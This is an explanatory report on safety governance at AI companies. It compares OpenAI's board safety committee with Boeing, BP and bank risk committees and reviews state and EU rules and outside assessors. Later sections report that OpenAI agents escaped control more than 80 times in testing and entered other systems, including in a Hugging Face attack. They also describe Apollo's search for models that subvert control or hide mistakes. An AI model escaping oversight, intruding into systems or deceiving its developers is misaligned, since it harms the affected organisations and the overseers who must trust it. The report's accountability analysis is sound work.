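Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year to discuss issues such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met.

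The council's failure is evidence about choosing members rather than about publishing recommendations, because the council collapsed without giving any advice. Opponents of openness could still cite the case, since publishing the members' names led to the collapse. But if Google had kept the names secret, the same objections would probably have surfaced later and damaged the council's credibility. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to create an ethics board. It never named that board's members, and outsiders learned almost nothing about the board's work.

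### The five questions compared

Italicized entries in the table are based only on the company's own statements. The others have some support from public documents, court filings, journalists or the advisers themselves. The entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI describe the 2025 policies discussed above, which the companies may have changed since.

| Organisation | Who advises | Who decides | Must the board see the advice? | What the public gets | When advice and business conflicted |
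|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | *Staff experts and colleagues who criticise their draft* | *The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and Trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role* | *Yes, usually after the decision* | Redacted Risk Reports, without the internal feedback | *Delayed Mythos*; dropped its promise to require safeguards whatever rivals did |
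| Google DeepMind | *Staff* | *Councils of managers* | No such rule in the framework | Test results and a general framework, but no council advice | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety document; the councils' advice is unknown |
| Microsoft | *Staff, and formerly a joint board with OpenAI* | *Senior executives* | No such rule for individual models | A general framework | Tested early GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval |
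| Meta | *Inside and outside researchers* | *Senior managers, unnamed* | No such rule in the framework | A general framework | Court documents suggest that Zuckerberg overrode warnings about minors |
| xAI | *Employees responsible for particular risks* | Not specified | No such rule in the framework | A general framework and some safety reports | Released Grok 4 before its safety report; Musk reportedly resisted limits on images |
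| Axon, 2018–2022 | Outside experts | Management | No known rule | The experts' full reports | Accepted advice on facial recognition; ignored it on drones, then paused |
| DeepMind Health, 2016–2018 | Outside reviewers | Management | No known rule | The reviewers' annual reports | Moved into Google after the reviewers had urged firmer separation |
| Google's council, 2019 | Outside experts, who never met | *Management* | No known rule | The members' names; *a summary was planned* | Closed before it gave any advice |

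## Board safety committees in aviation, oil and banking

Boeing, BP and many large American banks put directors in charge of overseeing safety or risk years before OpenAI did. Findings by outsiders suggest that a board committee can reduce harm but does not guarantee safety. BP had a board committee that received safety reports when its Texas City refinery exploded in 2005, and Boeing had one when a panel blew out of an airliner in 2024.

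### What Boeing's board set up

The two 737 MAX crashes that led to the shareholders' lawsuit killed 346 people. Boeing's directors responded by forming a temporary committee to study how the company designed and developed aircraft. The committee sent its recommendations to the full board on 26 August 2019. That month the board also created the Aerospace Safety Committee, a permanent committee of directors whose remit covers the design, manufacture and maintenance of aircraft.

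On 25 September, Boeing (2019) announced the new committee and the recommendations, which the full board had adopted. Five days later, Boeing (2019) described how its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, was responding. OpenAI followed much the same procedure in 2024, but Boeing's announcements gave outsiders more to check. All of Boeing's engineers would report up to the chief engineer, and a new safety organisation would report to both the chief engineer and the directors' committee, giving the committee a source of information besides the chief executive.

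According to Insurance Journal (2019), the committee's first members were Edmund Giambastiani, a career nuclear submarine officer; Lynn Good, chief executive of the electricity company Duke Energy; and Lawrence Kellner, former head of Continental Airlines. All three had worked in organisations where mistakes can kill people, though none of those jobs involved building aircraft.

The committee also advised on which safety measures should affect executives' pay. Boeing began publishing an annual safety report, and its *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2022) reports that the company had made "fundamental changes" to its oversight of safety. But this was management's account of its own work, which is no substitute for seeing what the directors' committee advised.

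### From the boardroom to the factory

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries. Four bolts that should have held the panel in place were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

Boeing's workers had opened the panel so that others could repair some rivets. The company's rules required a record of the removal, which would have led to an inspection, but nobody made the record. NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) concluded that workers had struggled to follow the removal procedure for at least ten years. Boeing had tried to correct this and failed.

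The problem was therefore about five years old when the board created its safety committee, and it remained more than four years later. The temporary committee of 2019 had concentrated on design and development, understandably, after two crashes that involved a design fault. The permanent committee could also ask about manufacturing, but it is unclear whether anyone told its members that factory workers often failed to record what they removed.

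The FAA, the aviation regulator, missed the problem too. It had accepted Boeing's attempts to fix the removal procedure. In 2020 it accepted the company's new safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards across the business. NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* reports that this system was inadequate in the two years before the accident and lacked formal FAA oversight.

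When the panel blew out, experts convened by the FAA had already spent ten months studying Boeing's safety culture. Congress had ordered the study after the two crashes. The experts read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, analysed seven staff surveys and interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA. Their report for the FAA, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, describes a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company.

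In 2019 Boeing launched a confidential reporting system called Speak Up. Employees told the experts that they doubted its anonymity and preferred to take safety concerns to their own managers. Those managers did not consistently enter the concerns into the safety management system, so a warning could easily stop many levels below the directors. A manager could even investigate a complaint from his or her own part of the company.

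Some of the measurements Boeing collected would not have helped the directors much either. For example, the company counted how many employees had completed safety training but did not measure whether they had learned anything. In 2022 Boeing paid executives 116 percent of their target annual bonus. The experts also calculated that product safety accounted for five of those 116 points, or about 4 percent of the money.

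The experts interviewed only one director, so their findings are more reliable on the workforce than on the committee. Boeing employs more than 1,000 people who carry out checks on the FAA's behalf. The experts found that its reorganisation had given managers fewer opportunities to interfere with these employees or retaliate against them, though managers could still influence their pay.

The FAA agreed with all 53 of the experts' recommendations and was tracking the completion of each one, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The following June, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended another independent review of Boeing's safety culture in *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*. NTSB members stressed that the whole company must understand the safety plan as well as its executives do,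 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

### BP's committee and the Baker Panel

BP's Texas City refinery exploded on 23 March 2005, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. That August the CSB, the US agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents, urged BP's board to commission an independent panel to review how the company oversaw safety at its North American refineries. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, chaired the panel. Its ten other members included a former head of the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and a trade union safety specialist.

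*The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing falls, vehicle accidents and other events that usually hurt one worker at a time, while process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. BP had mostly used injury rates to judge both. When the rates improved, the company wrongly concluded that it was preventing explosions too, although a refinery can greatly reduce falls without inspecting its pressure valves.

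BP's board already had an Environment and Ethics Assurance Committee, which received management's annual safety reports for 1999 to 2005. The reports covered process safety, but the directors relied on what management presented. Baker and colleagues found a "substantial gulf" between how well BP thought its safety systems were working and how well they actually were.

The way BP combined its figures probably widened that gap. By the time information formally reached the head of the refining business, it no longer showed each refinery separately. Suppose four refineries are each late with 2 percent of their safety inspections and a fifth is late with 32 percent. A director who sees only the average, 8 percent, might be slightly worried but wouldn't know that one refinery has a serious problem.

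In the ninth of its ten recommendations, the panel called on BP's directors to hire an independent monitor for at least five years, who would report to them annually on BP's progress in carrying out the panel's advice. The panel said the directors should also report publicly on that progress and on the refineries' continuing safety performance. Because the panel's report was public, anyone could compare BP's progress with the original recommendations.

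In May 2007, BP appointed L. Duane Wilson, a retired ConocoPhillips executive who had served on the panel, as its independent expert (BP, 2007). He knew refineries and understood exactly what the panel had meant, but because he had been a member, he was less likely than a newcomer to question its recommendations.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) conducted its own investigation of the explosion and recommended that BP appoint a new director with expertise in process safety (*U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*). BP instead added several directors with relevant backgrounds and had an independent refinery expert advise the board's safety committee. CSB (2016) accepted this as a reasonable alternative and closed the recommendation nine years after making it.

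The record at the refineries was mixed. In October 2009, more than two years after Wilson's appointment, the US workplace safety regulator proposed fining BP $87 million, its largest penalty to that point, mostly for failing to fix hazards at Texas City that the company had agreed to fix after the explosion. BP disputed the fine but later agreed to pay about $50 million of it. An independent expert could tell the board that work was late, but the directors still had to make managers finish it.

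### Why the expert's work did not reach the drilling rig

On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

Neither the Baker Panel nor Wilson had been responsible for drilling, which belonged to a different division of BP. The government's 2005 request concerned refineries, and both BP's charter for the panel and Wilson's appointment covered only the company's five American ones. The rig belonged to a contractor, Transocean, and investors later alleged in court that BP's new safety management system did not apply to contractor-owned rigs.

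The panel's narrow scope was reasonable, because it could not have examined every BP operation properly in a little over a year. But the directors could have applied the same lessons to drilling. The panel had warned them that BP tended not to spread lessons between sites, since it had failed to apply what it learned from the 2000 accidents at Grangemouth, Scotland, to its American refineries.

The similarities between the two disasters make the omission hard to excuse. Managers from BP and Transocean were visiting Deepwater Horizon on the day of the blowout, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. In 2012, government investigators reported that the two companies had again paid too much attention to personal injuries and too little to the risk of a major accident.

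The crew misread a pressure test that day and believed the well was sealed. An expert reporting to the board probably would not have caught that mistake, but might well have noticed that BP was judging drilling safety by the wrong numbers. In 2012 BP's board appointed a second independent expert, Carl Sandlin, to monitor safety improvements in its drilling business.

### Learning from banks

A few disasters are weak evidence of whether safety committees work in general. Suppose a company averages one serious accident every ten years, and an effective committee would halve the risk. The chance of five years without an accident is 61 percent if the committee achieves nothing and 78 percent if it is effective. Someone who starts out 50 percent confident that the committee is effective should be only 56 percent confident after five years without an accident, and still 36 percent confident if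 there was at least one in that time.

Researchers can learn more from banks, because there are many of them and the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 tested them all at once. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) covers 74 large American companies that own banks. It combines six measures into an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was.

Four of these concern the chief risk officer, the executive responsible for keeping the bank's risks within limits: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was a senior executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Pay is a rough measure of power, since a chief executive will find it harder to ignore someone who earns nearly as much. The other two concern the directors' risk committee: whether an independent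 member had finance experience, and how often the committee met.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured "tail risk", the average loss on a bank's shares during the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year (about 12 or 13 days). Banks that scored higher on the index before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns during it. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

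*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid, 2012) addresses a question even closer to the dispute about AI committees. It compares banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board with banks where that officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Banks whose risk officer reported to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' investment) during the crisis. Conventional measures of good governance, such as the share of independent directors, mostly had no clear relationship with performance, and some were associated with worse results.

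### What the bank studies can show

An alternative explanation is that cautious banks hire powerful risk officers. In the invented example below, risk officers have no effect, but most cautious banks have a powerful one, and cautious banks are much less likely than bold ones to lose heavily in a crisis.

| Type of bank | Heavy losses with a strong risk officer | Heavy losses without one |
|---|---|---|
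| Cautious | 4 of 40 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Bold | 4 of 10 (40%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| All banks | 8 of 50 (16%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would think strong risk officers cut the danger by more than half. *This Time Is the Same* (Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz, 2012) provides evidence that lasting differences of this kind exist. It found that banks whose shares did badly in the 1998 financial crisis tended to do badly again in 2007 to 2009.

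Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes permanent differences in caution but not temporary ones. A new chief executive might promote the risk officer and cut back risky lending in the same year, and the promotion would then appear to have caused the whole drop in risk. Regulators could also distort the results in the opposite direction by pressing the riskiest banks to strengthen their controls, which would make those controls look useless.

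Later research is less favourable to board committees. In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2021), Stulz and three colleagues found that banks did not become less risky, on average, after setting up a risk committee. They argue that this is not a failure, because the committee's job is to help a bank take the right amount of risk, which may not be less than it already takes. That is a fair defence of a bank's committee, but it would be a poor defence of an AI company's committee if the people exposed to the risk were not the ones who profited from it.

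Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017) found in *The Hazards of Expert Control* that large American banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new, risky derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets). The researchers suggest that some officers saw their job as raising returns, and that other managers policed themselves less once somebody else was responsible for risk. If so, engineers at an AI company might be a little less careful because they expect a safety committee to catch their mistakes.

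These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Pernell and colleagues studied the appointment of a risk officer, and Stulz and colleagues the creation of a committee. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much power the risk managers had, while Aebi and colleagues looked at whom the risk officer reported to. A bank can create a post or a committee without giving it any influence. So the bank studies provide moderate evidence for having a powerful risk officer who reports directly to the board, and weak evidence for having a committee alone.

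### What the committees needed

BP's experience shows that a safety committee's scope must cover current risks, even when they differ from those that caused the last accident. BP's directors concentrated on refineries after a refinery explosion, just as Boeing's temporary committee concentrated on design after a design fault. OpenAI risks the same mistake if its committee can veto releases but has little say over testing.

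Direct access to staff matters because management can leave out important information without meaning to deceive anyone. BP's managers combined figures from several refineries, and Boeing's did not pass on some of what workers told them. The bank studies suggest that having the head of risk report to the directors would be a fairly simple improvement. OpenAI's management-level Safety Advisory Group resembles the weaker arrangement in Aebi and colleagues' comparison.

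Directors also need to understand the specific danger they oversee. BP's board knew that injuries were falling, but specialists had to explain why that was little reassurance. Kolter and Christiano make OpenAI's committee strong in this respect. BP's independent expert also had a defined task and several years to do it, which directors usually don't have.

Boeing and BP were both weakest at follow-up. Boeing failed for at least ten years to fix one procedure, and safety audits at BP's refineries repeatedly found the same problems. When a committee is promised a fix, it has to check later whether the fix was made, preferably by asking the people who do the work. With BP's five-year monitor and the FAA's list of 53 recommendations, someone was at least responsible for checking.

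### How AI companies differ

An AI company's directors would find it harder to tell whether safety was improving. Refineries can count leaks and overdue inspections, airlines can count accidents per million flights, and banks can count bad loans. These measures can mislead, as injury rates did at BP, but people agree on what they mean. AI companies have test scores and incident reports, but no agreed way to use them to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

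Boeing, BP and the banks also answered to regulators who could inspect them and restrict what they did. After the panel blew out, the FAA grounded similar aircraft and stopped Boeing from increasing 737 MAX production. American AI companies don't need a licence to release a model, so an AI safety committee has less outside help if management resists it. Much of what is known about Boeing's and BP's failures also comes from official investigations. Without them, the public would probably have had to rely on the companies' own accounts.

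The pace of work also differs. Boeing takes years to develop an airliner, which then stays in service for decades, so a committee that meets a few times a year can still influence the design. AI companies release new models every few months, and a dangerous test can go wrong within hours.

An AI company's committee has an easier job in one respect, because it has fewer products to review. Boeing had about 170,000 employees and was building hundreds of airliners a year when the panel blew out, so its directors could not have checked each plane for missing bolts. OpenAI has thousands of employees and releases far fewer major models, so a committee could realistically examine each one before release and talk to the people who tested it.

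## Laws, auditors and outside assessors

American AI companies still don't need a licence to release a model, but governments in the United States and Europe have begun to make them explain how they manage catastrophic risks. The rules in California, New York and the EU don't specifically require a company to disclose what its safety committee advised. OpenAI has let outside researchers into its offices, on terms it largely controls.

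### The argument over outside rules

Supporters of outside rules object that a company controls both board review and voluntary publication. Management chooses what to tell directors, who then choose what to tell the public, and the company can change either arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. Axon replaced its ethics board after most members resigned, and Anthropic withdrew its promise not to go ahead without adequate safeguards. A legal requirement would have been harder to drop. It would also have bound competitors, so a cautious company would lose less by obeying it.

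Opponents expect lawyers to write documents to satisfy a regulator with too few specialists to judge them, and safety researchers to fill in forms when they could be running tests. Each outsider who receives a detailed account of a weakness could leak it or lose it to hackers. An audit that takes four months might end after the company has replaced the model.

Regulators can reduce the risk of leaks by keeping reports confidential, and an audit of a company's procedures doesn't have to delay any particular launch. Paperwork is harder to avoid, because the laws passed so far mostly require companies to document their procedures and follow them.

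### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The law defines a catastrophe roughly as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

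The framework required by SB 53 must describe how the company uses outside assessors, how it handles risks from models that only its employees use, and how its internal governance ensures that staff carry out the rest of the framework. The law doesn't require a safety committee, so a company could comply by describing a process in which one executive decides everything and then following it.

When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and disclose how much outsiders were involved. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These reports to the state are exempt from public records requests. The company can redact its public documents to protect trade secrets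 or security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the original for five years.

That addresses much of the worry about leaks, but a summary of a risk assessment need not include the committee's advice. A company could accurately report that it judged a risk acceptable without mentioning that its safety committee had disagreed.

SB 53 does more to get warnings to directors. A large developer must give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report a specific and substantial danger to the public. The developer must update the employee every month on what it is doing about the report. It must also share such reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director the report accuses.

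In June 2026, OpenAI employees advised that stopping the cybersecurity test was not required. A colleague alarmed by that advice could have used this channel. But the attack on Hugging Face came less than three weeks later, and a quarterly report might not have reached the directors until long after that. The law also refers to the developer's own directors, not the nonprofit's, though this probably matters little in practice because OpenAI's two boards overlap.

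The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows SB 53 closely. Large developers must publish a similar framework, but they have only 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. New York did not copy California's rule on passing employees' concerns to directors, so a state official could learn of an incident before the company's board does.

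Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits. An auditor can compare what a company promised in its published framework with what it did, and could ask for the safety committee's minutes as evidence. A weak audit might confirm only that the committee met, which would be about as informative as Boeing's count of employees who had completed safety training. A better one would check what the committee asked for and whether management did it. Even then, the public would learn about the committee's advice only if the auditor's published findings included it.

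The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed rules on internal governance. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a company must make a person or group, such as a risk committee of the board, responsible for overseeing how it manages severe risks. Somebody else must check that the company's methods work and report to the overseers, much as Schuett's internal auditors would.

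The company must also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report has to justify accepting the remaining risks and describe how the company decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders' input informed the decision. A company whose committee had urged a delay would struggle to describe its decision honestly without mentioning that. But the code doesn't specifically require the report to include the committee's advice, and the public gets at most a summary of the report.

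### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with President Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary "statement of principles" that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". Each company is to have a board committee and an outside auditor.

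OpenAI and Anthropic already had board safety committees, so the accord would probably change more at xAI. But nobody can sue a company for breaking the accord. Federal pressure may also be weak, because Trump opposes slowing AI development and signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws.

| Rule | What it requires inside the company | Who must receive the committee's advice |
|---|---|---|
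| California's SB 53 | A published framework; employees' warnings reach directors every quarter | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published framework | Nobody |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits | An auditor could ask for it |
| EU code of practice | Named people responsible for overseeing and checking risk management | Nobody by name, but the AI Office receives an account of the decision |
| White House accord | A board committee and an outside auditor, both voluntary | Nobody, on the reported terms |

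### OpenAI's two frameworks

A company that faces penalties for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less. The coalition Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI promised less in May 2026, when it published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. The coalition calls the new framework a "watered-down" version of the voluntary Preparedness Framework and identifies four commitments that are missing or weaker.

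The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a model once it reaches the Critical threshold, for which the framework does not yet specify safeguards. It also commits the company to work with outside testers, whereas under the newer document OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The Preparedness Framework makes the management-level Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. It also covers models used inside the company, while the newer document is mostly about models released outside it.

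The last difference is probably the most important, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. SB 53 does require a framework to address internal use, so OpenAI could not lawfully leave the subject out altogether.

The coalition cites the sections it compares, so its comparison is easy to check, and the legally binding document does appear weaker on these four points. For example, if OpenAI skipped outside testing before a launch, it would break its voluntary commitment but probably not the one that carries a penalty. The newer document is stronger only on changes to the rules, where it gives the SSC a role that the older one doesn't.

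A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California is suing OpenAI partly over what it told the public about safety. But proving that a company misled people is harder than showing that it broke a specific clause. OpenAI has so far kept its stronger policy, the Preparedness Framework. The law has added a second set of promises that a court can enforce, but these are safer for the company to make.

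### Outsiders inside OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar promise. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro quotes the company as saying assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different stages of training.

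| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI chooses which employees it may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
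| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

These terms are better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could query the model and read its reasoning, and OpenAI answered some questions about its risks. But METR was working under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its published account, so it could hardly tell the public anything OpenAI wanted to keep private.

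Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains the new arrangement most clearly. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides the computing power and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

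Transluce will also give the SSC its complete, unredacted findings. That partly remedies one of the committee's main weaknesses, its dependence on management for information. If executives told the SSC that the company's tests for deception were reliable, members could check that claim against Transluce's report. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the SSC, and it can also approach the committee directly.

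However, Transluce's report covers only one part of OpenAI's safety work, and the public may not learn what the SSC does with it. The SSC could read a damaging section about an unreleased model, accept management's explanation, and disclose neither. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a longer assessment in early 2027, which would include how test results affect decisions to release models.

### What Apollo may publish

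Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team is looking for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods people use to align or control it or its successors. Apollo wants to know whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when employees use the models, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice.

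Apollo plans two public reports, and OpenAI has the right to request redactions in both. If Apollo found a training record showing that a model had learned to hide its mistakes, it might have to withhold the record, but it could tell readers that its conclusion rested on evidence they couldn't see. Readers would have to trust Apollo, which is still better than relying on OpenAI's description of its own work.

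Apollo has less freedom to publish what it learns from conversations with employees. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, it can do so only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that it declined. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and careless remarks, but it makes interviews least useful when an employee knows something that management disputes and no document confirms.

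OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before readers learn about them. This was one of seven principles the company proposed for assessors in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short delay is sensible if a finding would help an attacker. A delay would be harder to defend if it withheld a finding about a launch decision until after the launch.

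### How far the pilots fall short of the pledge

By their own description, the agreements don't give assessors the same access as employees. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Under those terms, an employee who wants to criticise a manager will probably stay silent.

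OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Altman had already made his pledge without those qualifications, though they are fair reasons to begin with a pilot, and Slack messages contain much that outsiders don't need to read. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that he had watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they were having the conversation at all.

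Mowshowitz's more important criticism is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo might establish that a model is deceptive, but nobody is assigned to find out whether the Safety Advisory Group had warned about it or whether leadership overruled the group. That would require auditing OpenAI's decisions as well as its models.

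Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve many of the assessors and choose whom they interview. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors' announcements confirm both points. Screening assessors for security risks and conflicts of interest is reasonable, but the power to approve them would also let OpenAI exclude a critic, so an assessor should disclose any rejection.

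Outside assessors need time as well as access. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, or at most 18 working days between them. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports often missed key details or were wrong. Apollo's six people will have roughly 500 working days between them over four months, which should allow them to read far more of the evidence themselves.

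By early December Apollo was publicly disputing its terms. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, accused Meinke of misrepresenting the initial access. Chen said assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run, transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

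Neither man identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders couldn't tell who was right. A public list of requests and refusals, like the one Transluce has promised, would help settle such disputes. Nightingale predicted Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Such a report could still embarrass OpenAI if it specified the missing evidence, and the right to publish it gives Apollo some leverage in the negotiations.

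### State investigations

State officials don't have to accept the company's terms. After the attack, Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Around the start of October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued a subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into incidents involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI responded that it looked forward to providing information about the attack and the steps it had taken since.

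On 2 November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware had also served an investigative subpoena. Delaware and California had negotiated the terms of OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier, so their officials already knew what powers the SSC was supposed to have. Investigators could also use a subpoena to obtain minutes and internal warnings that the company would never have published.

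### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the complaint. He alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its development and testing, and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also alleges that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or many people.

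According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are company-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds that Bonta accuses the company of ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped, despite assuring the public that it constantly oversaw the testing. The Associated Press quotes his allegation that the full extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

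OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman said that since the attack the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports.

The reported allegations about oversight concern how the company ran and monitored its tests, not how the SSC did its job. Neither of the two claims is for breach of the 2025 memorandum that set out the committee's powers. However, the SSC is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which is a defendant alongside the business. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can ask what the committee knew before the attack and demand relevant documents. A court could seal those documents, but the public learned of the SSC's two formal requests for delay only because Kolter testified in a different lawsuit.

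California is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled. The state is also seeking OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct and a court order requiring the company to change its practices. The order could matter much more than the fines, because a judge could set conditions for testing that neither management nor the SSC could waive. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.
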